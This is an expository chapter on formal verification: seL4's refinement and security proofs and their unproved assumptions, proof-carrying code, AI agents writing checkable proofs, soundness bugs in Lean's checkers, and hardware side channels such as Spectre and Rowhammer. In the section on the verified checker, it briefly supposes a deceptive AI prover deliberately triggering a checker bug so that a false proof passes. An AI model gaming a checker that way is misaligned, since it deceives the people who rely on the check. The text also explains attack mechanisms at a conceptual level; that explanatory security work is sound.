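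The link between neighboring descriptions is refinement. A concrete system C refines an abstract system A if every behavior of C is also a possible behavior of A:

behaviors(C) ⊆ behaviors(A)

A kernel has far too many behaviors to list, so a proof of refinement usually compares single steps. The prover defines a relation R that matches states of C with states of A, and then shows two things:

- Every initial state of C matches an initial state of A.
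- Whenever c matches a and C can move from c to c′, A can move from a to some state a′ that matches c′.

If both hold, A can follow C through a run of any length. The second condition often fails in states that make no sense, such as one where a list of threads loops back on itself. So the prover must also show that the kernel never enters such states.

A simplified scheduler, the part of a kernel that picks the next thread to run, shows how this works. Suppose threads X, Y and Z are ready. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread. The executable specification requires it to take the thread at the front of a queue, and the C code follows a pointer to the first item in a list. If X is at the front, the C code picks X, which both specifications allow. If a bug left the pointer aimed at a deleted thread, neither specification would have a matching step, and the proof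 would fail.

Refinement guarantees only what the specification requires. A scheduler that always picked the same thread would also refine the abstract specification, even though the other threads would never run. Ruling that out requires a stricter specification.

The last link in the proof runs from the C code to the binary. The seL4 team compiles the kernel with GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably contains bugs. A separate set of tools proves that the particular binary GCC produced matches the meaning the main proof gives to the C code, so GCC itself doesn't need to be verified. If a compiler bug broke this match, the check would fail before anyone installed the kernel. These tools hand much of the work to automatic provers outside Isabelle/HOL, so the result is not strictly a single theorem in one system.

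The proofs take the compiler out of the TCB, since the tools would catch its mistakes. Heiser says they take the kernel out too, but the kernel is still trusted, and the proof is a reason to think it is also trustworthy.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Because a correct kernel is only as secure as its specification, the researchers also proved security properties of the specification, which carry over to the C code through refinement. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, there are three:

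- Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorization.
- Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn another's information without authorization.
- Availability means that a program cannot interfere with another's authorized use of resources.

Integrity proofs can reveal mistakes that a proof of functional correctness would miss. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a flaw that could undo changes to a virtual machine's timer settings. Alison Felizzi and Ryan Barry found it independently, Barry while working on the integrity proofs for 64-bit Arm processors. A proof of functional correctness compares the code with its specification, so it cannot catch such a flaw if the specification contains the same mistake.

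Integrity depends on how the first process distributes capabilities. Klein and colleagues also proved that programs cannot use the kernel to gain authority beyond the limits set by that initial distribution. In the heating system, the network program therefore cannot obtain a capability for the heater by combining system calls, so the designer only has to check the initial distribution.

The definition of confidentiality compares two runs of the same system that initially differ only in secret data, which program P is not allowed to see. Confidentiality holds if P's observations stay identical in both runs, whatever the secret data are. This property is formally called noninterference.

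Refinement does not automatically preserve confidentiality. In the scheduler example, the C code could pick thread X when a secret bit is 0 and thread Y when it is 1. The specification allows either choice, but a program that noticed which thread ran would learn the secret. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove such open choices from the specification before they could prove confidentiality for the code.

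The confidentiality theorem applies between domains, which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a schedule. Until 2026, developers had to build one fixed schedule into the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification work, then added and verified a way to load new schedules. A system can now use long turns while its virtual machines start up and shorter ones afterwards. The theorem still does not cover timing leaks.

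Memory stays available largely because programs supply the kernel's memory themselves. Processor time is harder to share, especially when a safety-critical task and a less important one need the same processor. Heiser gives the example of a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of processing every 100 milliseconds. Giving the loop the highest priority could make the machine lose network packets while the loop runs. seL4's mixed-criticality version can instead let a network driver interrupt the loop for no more than 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves the loop enough processor time to meet its deadline.

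All these guarantees require a correctly configured system. For some versions of seL4, there is also a proof that the setup program gives each program the capabilities the developer specified, but the developer can still specify the wrong ones.

### The cost of the proof

The first proof took 200,000 lines to cover about 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof for each line of C. It took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools, which works out to fewer than 800 lines of C per person per year. The whole project took about 25 person-years. Heiser says verification was no more expensive than conventional methods for highly assured software, which provide no proof. He also thinks such an effort makes sense only for software that many systems can reuse.

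The proof needs maintenance because a change to the kernel can break it. By 2014, the proofs and specifications had 480,000 lines, and the proof base now has well over a million. The developers sometimes leave small flaws in place to avoid updating the proofs. In 2026, they decided not to correct an inconsistent definition of the highest memory address available to programs, partly because the proofs would have had to change.

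Heiser takes verification effort to grow with the square of the specification's size. On that basis, verifying a kernel with a specification ten times the size of seL4's would take 1,100 person-years.

The effort falls if the designer can split the system into modules and verify each one separately. If a specification of size n takes an effort of n², k equal modules take a total of

k × (n/k)² = n²/k

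so splitting the larger kernel into ten modules would reduce the effort from 1,100 person-years to 110. In practice the saving would be smaller, since the modules' specifications would probably be longer in total than a single one. seL4 itself cannot benefit much from this. After the designers had removed everything that could run elsewhere, the functions that remained depended heavily on one another.

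Programs that run on seL4 are easier to separate because the kernel isolates them and enforces the interfaces between them. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group builds on seL4, consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines each. Early experiments suggest that automated tools can verify such components one at a time. Under the quadratic rule, verifying a small kernel and many small programs therefore takes less effort than verifying one large system.

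Both estimates assume that people write the proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported that AI agents had written about 6.5 million lines of checked proof about the Signal messaging app's encryption library.

### Coverage in late 2026

Developers can build seL4 for many processors and with many options, but each proof applies only to certain combinations, called verified configurations.

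| Feature | Status of the proofs |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Functional correctness, binary and security properties |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness, binary and security properties |
| 64-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity and, since August 2026, confidentiality |
| Virtual machines on Intel-type (x86-64) processors | Unverified |
| Mixed-criticality scheduling | Functional correctness on RISC-V since June 2026, with 64-bit Arm under way |
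| Several processor cores | Unverified |

*seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (microkerneldude) reports that the RISC-V proof was the first on a 64-bit architecture to cover the binary code. Heiser (2022) announced in *The seL4 report* that the security proofs for RISC-V were also complete. Since November 2025, every Arm machine that seL4 supports has had at least one verified configuration.

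The restriction to a single core is serious, because most modern processors have several. When cores share one kernel, two of them can change the same data at the same time, so a proof has to cover every way their steps might interleave. Proofcraft is working on a simpler multikernel design, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4. Programs could still use several cores for speed.

### What the proof takes for granted

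Even in a verified configuration, some of the kernel is unproved. Klein and colleagues listed four verification assumptions for the functional correctness proof:

- The hand-written assembly code is correct. This includes code that saves one program's data from the processor's registers and loads another's.
- The boot code, which runs before any program starts, sets the kernel up properly.
- The kernel manages the caches correctly. These are small, fast memories that hold copies of data from the main memory.
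- The hardware behaves as the formal model of it describes.

Where no proof covers the binary, users also have to trust the compiler and linker. They have to trust Isabelle/HOL as well, though the part that checks proofs is small by design.

These assumptions have not always held. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that the developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code, even in verified configurations. These include defects related to the hardware, compiler and boot code.

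### Flaws in the unproved parts

In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) disclosed a flaw that let a program crash verified versions of the kernel on 32-bit Arm. The program made a block of memory accessible through a page table, which tells the processor where each piece of memory is. It then removed the page table but kept its capability for the block. If it asked the kernel to update the cache for that block, the processor could not find the memory, and the whole system stopped.

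The kernel should have checked that the block was still accessible. The proof could not reveal the missing check because it assumed that cache operations were correct. The flaw affected every earlier version of seL4. Four months before, Heiser had written that verification ruled out kernel crashes, which is true only if the proof's assumptions hold.

Least privilege limited the danger because triggering the crash required several capabilities that two standard toolkits for building seL4 systems do not give to ordinary components.

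The second flaw concerned PAR_EL1, the register where Arm processors store the result of a memory address lookup. When seL4 switched between virtual machines, it did not keep their values of this register separate. If one guest operating system looked up an address and lost the processor before reading the result, another guest could overwrite the register, and the first would then read the wrong value. The flaw affected verified configurations too, because correct switching between programs was an assumption of the proof. The Foundation rated it medium severity because it exposed only one register and did not affect ordinary programs.

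A third flaw was more dangerous but affected only unverified configurations on x86-64 processors. A virtual machine has a manager, an ordinary program that sets it up and handles its requests. If the manager and the guest were both malicious, they could make the kernel jump to an address of their choice and run their code with full control of the machine. A correct kernel keeps the manager outside other programs' TCB, because the manager can harm only its own guest, but this flaw put every such manager back inside that TCB.

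The table adds two crashes from earlier releases, including one described in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024).

| Release | Flaw | Verified configurations affected |
|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0, July 2024 | An interrupt for an unattached virtual processor crashed multicore Arm systems | No |
| 14.0.0, November 2025 | Wrong records of virtual processors let a program crash x86 systems | No |
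| 16.0.0, July 2026 | A cache operation on inaccessible memory crashed 32-bit Arm systems | Yes, through cache management |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | Virtual machines on Arm could overwrite one another's PAR_EL1 register | Yes, through switching between programs |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | A malicious manager and guest could take over the kernel on x86-64 | No |

The developers then audited the code that the proofs do not cover. Release 17.0.0, in autumn 2026, fixed problems in unverified configurations and in the unproved parts of verified ones. Some of the fixes were relevant to security. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

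### The record of the proved code

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect since the integrity proofs were finished. Heiser quotes a rule of thumb that ordinary software has one to three bugs per thousand lines, so 10,000 lines should have at least ten. Even if each bug had only a 50 percent chance of being found, the chance that all ten would stay hidden is about one in a thousand.

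Use in the field has given bugs in seL4 some opportunity to appear. It has run in aircraft, national security systems and, since 2024, NIO's electric cars. In 2021, DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited hackers at DEF CON to take over a drone, and none of them compromised its seL4-based system. Like qmail's unclaimed prize, this is only weak evidence, because a few days at a conference is little time to find a flaw in unfamiliar software.

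The clean record also depends on what counts as a defect. A functional correctness defect is a difference between the code and its specification, so the July 2026 crash does not count, even though it stopped the machine. Proved code can differ from its specification only if something is wrong with the proof itself, such as an error in the model of the C language or in the proof checker. The record is therefore good evidence that these tools are sound, but it does not show that the specification is what users want or that a verified system never fails.

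Part of this record may reflect where people looked for bugs. The 2026 audit concentrated on the unproved code, and people who believe the proof have little reason to search the verified code. But the developers run hundreds of tests on every change to the kernel, including tests of the verified code. The seL4 Foundation also points to CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof. Researchers spent about six CPU-years trying to make it produce wrong code and failed, although they succeeded with every other compiler they tested.

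Careful programming cannot be the whole explanation either, because the same programmers wrote seL4's unverified configurations, which still have some defects, though fewer than ordinary software. When Proofcraft began verifying the mixed-criticality version, which had existed for years, the proofs uncovered a number of problems that release 16.0.0 fixed.

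## Proof-carrying code and checkable output from untrusted producers

People who use seL4 don't have to trust the team that wrote its proof, because they can check the proof themselves in Isabelle/HOL. A supplier the recipient doesn't know can likewise send a program with a proof that it is safe. The recipient can then run a proof checker, a small program that accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so the recipient's TCB doesn't have to include the supplier or any of the supplier's tools.

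Necula and Lee (1996) introduced this idea as proof-carrying code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. They wanted to let users install their own code inside an operating-system kernel, where it runs fastest but could overwrite anything. Interpreting such code one instruction at a time or inserting checks into it protects the kernel but slows the code down. A proof of safety needs checking only once, and the producer has the harder job, since a proof can take years to find but is routine to check.

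### A policy, a program and a proof

The scheme has five steps:

1. The consumer, in this case the kernel, publishes a safety policy. It contains a precondition, which states what the kernel guarantees when the code starts, and the rules that a proof may use.
2. The producer writes a program and computes its verification condition, a formula whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
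3. The producer proves the formula and sends the machine code and the proof to the consumer.
4. The consumer computes the verification condition again from the code it received.
5. The proof checker tests whether the proof establishes that formula. If it does, the consumer runs the code without further checks.

The consumer has to compute the formula itself, because a dishonest producer could otherwise attach a valid proof of something irrelevant.

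Suppose a kernel lets users install a routine that looks up one entry in a table of eight numbers, a[0] to a[7]. The kernel passes the routine an index i, which could be any whole number from zero up. The routine may read those eight numbers and no other memory. A producer sends three instructions:

1. Replace i with i AND 7, which keeps only the last three binary digits of i.
2. Load a[i].
3. Return.

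The consumer works backwards from the end. Returning is always safe, so it adds no condition. Loading a[i] is safe only if a[i] is readable. The first instruction changes i, so the consumer substitutes the new value, and the condition becomes that a[i AND 7] is readable. With the precondition, the formula is:

for every i: (a[j] is readable for every j from 0 to 7) ⇒ a[i AND 7] is readable

The proof is short. Three binary digits can represent only the numbers 0 to 7, so i AND 7 is one of the values of j that the precondition covers.

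Without the first instruction, the formula would have no proof, because i might be 9. No method can find a proof for every safe program, but a producer who can't find one can often add an instruction like this one to make the proof easier.

Policies can also be more precise than a list of readable addresses. In Necula and Lee's example, each entry in a kernel table had a tag and a data word, and a user's code could change the data word only if the tag was not zero. Their system automatically proved a seven-instruction routine safe, and the checker, about five pages of C, validated the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

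### What happens if someone tampers

An attacker might change the code or the proof on its way to the consumer. The table shows some changes to the array routine.

| Change | New verification condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AND 7 becomes AND 15 | a[i AND 15] is readable | Rejected, because no proof exists |
| AND 7 becomes AND 3 | a[i AND 3] is readable | Rejected with the old proof, accepted with a new one |
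| An extra instruction doubles the number after loading it | Unchanged | Accepted |
| One step of the proof changes | Unchanged | Rejected, unless the altered proof is also valid |

A tampered routine that passes the check still reads only the eight permitted numbers, so tampering is either caught or harmless by the policy's standard. But a routine that doubles its answer could meet that standard and do a lot of damage to someone who relies on the answer. To rule that out, the consumer would have to add a condition on the result to the policy.

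Necula and Lee pointed out that a digital signature shows where a program came from, but a supplier can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. The XZ attacker had become one of the project's maintainers, so checking the supplier's identity would not have stopped the backdoor.

### The packet-filter experiments

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small routines that determine which incoming network packets to pass to a program. The policy let a filter read only the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, and write only to the scratch memory. A filter could jump only forwards, which guaranteed that it would finish.

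| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

On a recording of 200,000 packets, these filters ran about ten times as fast as the same filters in a standard interpreter and about 25 percent faster than filters with inserted checks. The TCP filter's extra speed made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with inserted checks. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets took about 28 seconds.

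These were tiny programs without loops. To prove anything about a loop, the producer needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every iteration, and automatic tools often cannot find one. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, but they had to write the invariant by hand. Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of the program, although theirs did not.

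### Certifying compilers, verified compilers and translation validation

Few programmers want to write proofs about machine code. Necula and Lee proposed a certifying compiler, which takes programs written in a language that rules out unsafe operations and produces the proof as it translates them. The consumer doesn't have to trust this compiler, because if a bug makes it produce unsafe code, no valid proof can accompany that code and the checker will reject it.

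CompCert, by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, is a verified C compiler. Its developers proved once, with the proof assistant Rocq, that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. This property is stronger than safety, but it does not make an unsafe source program safe. For example, CompCert will not add a bounds check that the programmer forgot.

In translation validation, a separate tool compares the source with the output after each compilation. The seL4 team's check on GCC's output works this way.

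| Method | What the proof shows | When the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying compiler | This output obeys a safety policy | At every compilation |
| Verified compiler | Every output behaves as its source does | Once, and again whenever the compiler changes |
| Translation validation | This output behaves as its source does | At every compilation |

The best test of CompCert came from Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues compiled these programs with several compilers and checked whether the results differed. They reported more than 325 bugs to the compilers' developers. Most compilers had bugs in the middle stage, which rearranges a program to make it faster, but they found none there in CompCert. Earlier versions of CompCert did produce some wrong code because of errors in the front end,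 which reads the source and had no proof at the time.

Another CompCert bug was in the formal model of the processor. PowerPC instructions have only 16 bits for a certain number, and the model left out this limit, so CompCert could generate an instruction with a number that did not fit. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into its final form, rejected the instruction before it could do any harm. As with seL4, the known bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover or that were assumed to be correct.

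### How small the checker can be

The TCB includes more than the five pages of C in Necula and Lee's checker, because the consumer also has to trust the program that computes the verification condition and the rules that proofs may use. If that program failed to add a condition for one kind of load instruction, an unsafe routine could come with a valid proof.

In one later system, the program that computed verification conditions had about 23,000 lines of C. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001), Andrew Appel objected to trusting such a program, and his version does without one. The consumer defines the processor's instructions and the meaning of "safe" directly in logic, and the producer has to prove from those definitions that the code is safe. The producer must also prove any convenient rules the proof relies on, such as rules about data types.

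Appel and colleagues later built a checker for such proofs that, together with the definitions, came to less than 2,700 lines. At the invented rate of 1 percent per thousand lines, the chance of an exploitable flaw in the trusted part drops from about 21 percent for 23,000 lines to about 3 percent for 2,700. But producers have much more to prove, which mattered a great deal when people had to write the proofs.

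### AI as the untrusted prover

AI models can now do much of that work, and they are well suited to being untrusted producers. Nobody can show that a model always reasons correctly, but a proof checker checks its proofs the same way it checks anyone else's.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of AI agents wrote a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The agents took 11 days and produced 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. People sometimes told the agents what to work on next but wrote only one line of Lean themselves, the statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

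Nobody has to read the 13 million lines to believe the theorem. Lean's checker and an independent checker, nanoda, both accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A tool called comparator confirmed that its final statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The agents wrote some false intermediate statements, and other agents caught several before anyone tried to prove them. A false statement that went unnoticed would have wasted time, but a sound checker would not have let the agents use it without a proof.

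Two months later, the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work turned up 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they had to work around a problem in one published argument.

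A checker can be small even when the proof is enormous, but the consumer still needs a computer with enough memory to hold the proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he describes in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

### Proofs about programs

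In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small AI model on existing seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 seL4 theorems whose proofs it had not seen. It proved 51.67 percent of them. The best earlier result was 27.06 percent, on a different set of 340 theorems.

The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved 77.6 percent of a larger set. Sledgehammer, a conventional automatic prover, proved 40.3 percent on its own. In the new system, a small model proposes the next step of a proof, Isabelle runs that step, and the search continues from the most promising position. The system discards positions for which a tool finds a counterexample, and it runs Sledgehammer if the search fails.

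The theorems that the system proved were mostly the easy ones. Their existing proofs made up only 36.2 percent of the proof lines in the test, and the system proved only around 20 percent of the theorems whose existing proofs are longer than ten lines. He and colleagues estimated that a person working with the system would save about 80 percent of the effort of writing proofs. But that average gives a one-line proof the same weight as a hundred-line proof, so the real saving is probably smaller.

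Both groups used models with about seven billion parameters, small enough to run on a local machine, so their results are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. On a smaller problem, *IsabeLLM* (2026) had a 94.4 percent success rate in repeated attempts to prove 16 lemmas about a consensus protocol, a method for computers to agree on shared data. The AI-written proofs about Signal's encryption library suggest that AI can also write long proofs about real software.

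In all these tests on seL4, people had already written the specification and the theorems. The models supplied only the proofs, the part a checker can verify.

### Flaws in the checkers

A proof checker faces the defender's dilemma on a small scale. If a flaw lets it accept one contradiction, a producer can use that contradiction to prove anything. AI models have made such flaws much easier to find.

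In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, even though it was wrong.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what happened. Lean lets users define new types of object that take other types as parameters. In some nested definitions, a parameter that nothing used disappeared before the checker had examined it, so a proof could hide a nonsensical expression there. A version of nanoda from the week before did examine that expression, but an unrelated bug led nanoda to accept it. Lean's developers fixed their own bug within an hour of getting a report about it.

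A second checker makes an attack harder because the attacker needs a flaw in each checker, though a single proof can exploit two different flaws. Checkers can also share a flaw. Lean4lean, a third checker, had the same bug as Lean's official checker because its developer had copied the design of that part.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, questioned whether independent checkers are worth the trouble. Paulson, who created Isabelle, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main checker had missed. In Isabelle, only a protected part of the program can create theorems, so the system doesn't need to store a complete proof for another checker. Paulson argued that systems that do store proofs tend to put too much into the trusted part.

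De Moura, Lean's creator, gave a partial answer two days later. An AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's official checker, and nanoda caught all of them. The cases were deliberate tests, not proofs anyone had relied on, but they show that a second checker can help. Stored proofs also let a consumer check a stranger's work in a separate process, which matters because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe another flaw, found with the help of an AI model, that could be exploited only if hostile code ran in the same process as the checker.

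Flaws can also lie below the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte extraction at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Someone could use both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

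Lean's checker was not at fault, because the false proof had to assume the compiled code's answer as an extra axiom. Lean lists this axiom when a user checks what the proof depends on, and a consumer who allows only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. People who run verified programs get no such warning. Even if someone had proved a Lean program correct using the logical definition, the compiled program could still have behaved differently.

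### A checker with its own proof

The developers responded by verifying a checker. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Anthropic's Claude models, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote a new checker called con-leche and proved that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory contains none. Con-leche also needs about 31 percent fewer instructions than the official checker to check Mathlib.

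In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls first trying the approach of a certifying compiler, asking Claude for a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic as it ran. The checker handled a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, whereas a proof about the checker itself adds no run-time overhead.

Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and supporting code. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, which has a different compiler, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A proof that passes both versions is unlikely to have passed because of a compiler bug. The approach is somewhat circular, because the official checker, whose bugs prompted this work, also checked con-leche's own proof. An accidental error in that proof would have gone unnoticed only if it triggered one of the checker's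 remaining bugs, which is improbable. A deceptive prover could trigger one on purpose, but Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being asked to.

### The statement that people still have to read

A sound checker can confirm that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what they think it means.

Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But in Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof will still succeed.

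In October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers. About 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claimed to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary. Someone who heard that the paper "came with a Lean proof" could have wrongly assumed that Lean had checked the main result.

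The anonymous website Artificial Wasteland found the same weakness in its own work. It had published 26 Lean files to support results on its pages. According to the site's *The Footprint Moved*, six checkers accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read than Fermat's because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's agents had proved it. That is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, a real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But if a definition included extra groups, the theorem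 would still be true, only weaker, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

| Result | What people have to read | What the checker reads |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One line, plus definitions in Mathlib | 13 million lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions | 43.1 million lines |
| seL4's functional correctness | An abstract specification of about 3,000 lines | About 200,000 lines in the first proof |

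Software gains the least from this exchange. By He and colleagues' count, seL4's specification is 3,000 lines, nearly a third as long as its C code. Even if AI made proofs easy to produce, the specification would be no shorter, and someone would still have to judge whether it describes a kernel worth having.

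## Spectre, Meltdown and other hardware flaws beneath the trusted software

Proofs about software, such as seL4 or an untrusted packet filter, rely on a model of the processor based on its instruction set, the manufacturer's description of what each instruction does. *For Safety's Sake* (Heiser, 2018) treated the instruction set as a contract between hardware and software. Chip designers can change the inside of a processor as long as programs still get the results the contract specifies.

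The contract covers results but not timing. An instruction that loads a number from memory must return the right number, but it may take a hundred times as long on one occasion as on another. Heiser argued that such a contract is no longer enough for security, because a program can learn secrets from how long operations take. Timing is one kind of side channel, which leaks information through a physical effect that the specification leaves out.

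### Traces of discarded work

A read from memory is fast if the data are already in one of the processor's caches. Otherwise it is slow, and the new data replace other data in the cache. Programs that take turns on a processor share its caches, so one program can time its own reads to work out which parts of the cache another has used.

Processors also save time by guessing. A program often has to choose between two paths, and the choice may depend on a number that takes several hundred processor cycles to arrive from memory. In speculative execution, the processor predicts the choice from past behavior, saves its state and continues along the predicted path instead of waiting. If the guess is wrong, the processor returns to the saved state and discards the work, but the work's effects on the cache remain. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explained that people had assumed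 wrong guesses were harmless because the processor undoes them.

Spectre exploits those effects. A program may check that an index falls within a table before reading the entry, but an attacker can cause the processor to predict that an out-of-range index will pass the check. The processor then briefly reads a secret from elsewhere in the program's memory, and its next steps change the cache in a way that depends on the secret. The processor discards the results, but the attacker can detect the cache change by timing memory accesses.

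The program under attack need not contain a bug. In the proof-carrying code example, the producer kept an index in range by computing i AND 7. A routine that instead checked that i was less than 8 before loading would also have had a valid proof, but a processor that mispredicted the branch could still read outside the table. The AND version has no branch to mispredict, so it should stay inside the table. Both routines satisfy the safety policy because its model of the processor leaves out misprediction.

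Kocher and colleagues demonstrated Spectre on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm processors in phones. They also wrote a JavaScript program, the kind any web page can contain, that read the memory of the browser process running it.

Meltdown, disclosed with Spectre in January 2018, was the simpler of the two. Operating systems used to keep the kernel's memory in every process's address space, marked as forbidden, because this made switching to the kernel faster. A program that tried to read that memory on an affected Intel processor got an error, but only after the processor had used the forbidden value in the instructions that followed. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed that any process could read the machine's entire physical memory this way on Linux and OS X, and much of it on Windows.

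Developers fixed Meltdown by reducing the attack surface. As *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains, they removed almost all of the kernel from each process's address space, so forbidden reads could no longer reach kernel data. Spectre is harder to fix. For the variant that exploits index checks, programmers must find the vulnerable places in each program and insert instructions that stop the processor from guessing there.

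Intel said that the affected devices were "operating as designed". According to Healthcare Innovation's *Meltdown-Spectre amplifies call for new hardware-software contract* (2018), Heiser took this to mean that Intel had kept to a contract it had written itself, and that if the contract didn't work for users, that was their problem.

Bernstein's isolated picture decoder relied on the processor not to leak secrets, an assumption he had already called "debatable" in 2007. He suggested that an interpreter might have to limit which instructions the decoder could use. The JavaScript attack suggests that this would not always have been enough, since browsers already restrict what JavaScript can do.

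### The theorem that survived

Verification of the seL4 kernel did not protect it from Meltdown or Spectre. In April 2018, seL4's developers wrote in Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis* that Meltdown affected seL4. Asked whether one program on seL4 could attack another through Spectre, their answer was "an unequivocal yes". They also expected the Meltdown patch to slow seL4 more than a conventional kernel, because a microkernel switches between address spaces more often.

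Even so, none of seL4's theorems turned out to be false. The kernel still meets its specification on a processor with these flaws, because the final results of its computations are correct. The integrity proof also holds, since Spectre and Meltdown read data without changing it. An attacker who reads a password can later use it to change data, but the kernel is then correctly carrying out requests made with a valid password.

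The confidentiality theorem is also still true, but it rules out leaks only through the channels included in its hardware model. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out that seL4's verification does not model time. In the model, two runs that differ only in a secret look identical to the spying program, but on a real processor one of them may be slower. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that the hardware model leaves out some channels.

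In July 2026, Coopersmith objected that formal proofs had not defended anyone against Spectre and Meltdown, because processors did things that the models left out. This is true, and it is a serious problem for anyone who bought a verified system to keep secrets. But the proof had explicitly excluded timing from the start, so the attacks exposed a gap that was already known.

### Rowhammer

Spectre and Meltdown leak information without changing the results that the instruction set specifies. Rowhammer can make those results wrong by corrupting data in memory. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in tightly packed rows, and a program that accesses the same rows very rapidly can disturb neighboring rows until some of their bits flip. In 2015, researchers at Google used this to take over a Linux machine from an ordinary program by flipping bits in a page table, which controls the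 memory a program can reach.

In the seL4 heating system, an attacker who had taken over the network program could use Spectre to read the heater controller's secrets, but could not switch the heater on directly. Rowhammer could give the network program access to the heater by flipping a bit in the right part of the kernel's records. The integrity theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that memory keeps what the kernel writes. Heiser wrote in 2026 that "all bets are off" if someone can make the hardware misbehave, as Rowhammer does.

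### Attacks on the repairs

Chipmakers responded to Spectre partly by isolating or wiping the branch predictor, the hardware that guesses which instructions will run next, when the processor switches programs or enters the kernel. Many later attacks get around that isolation.

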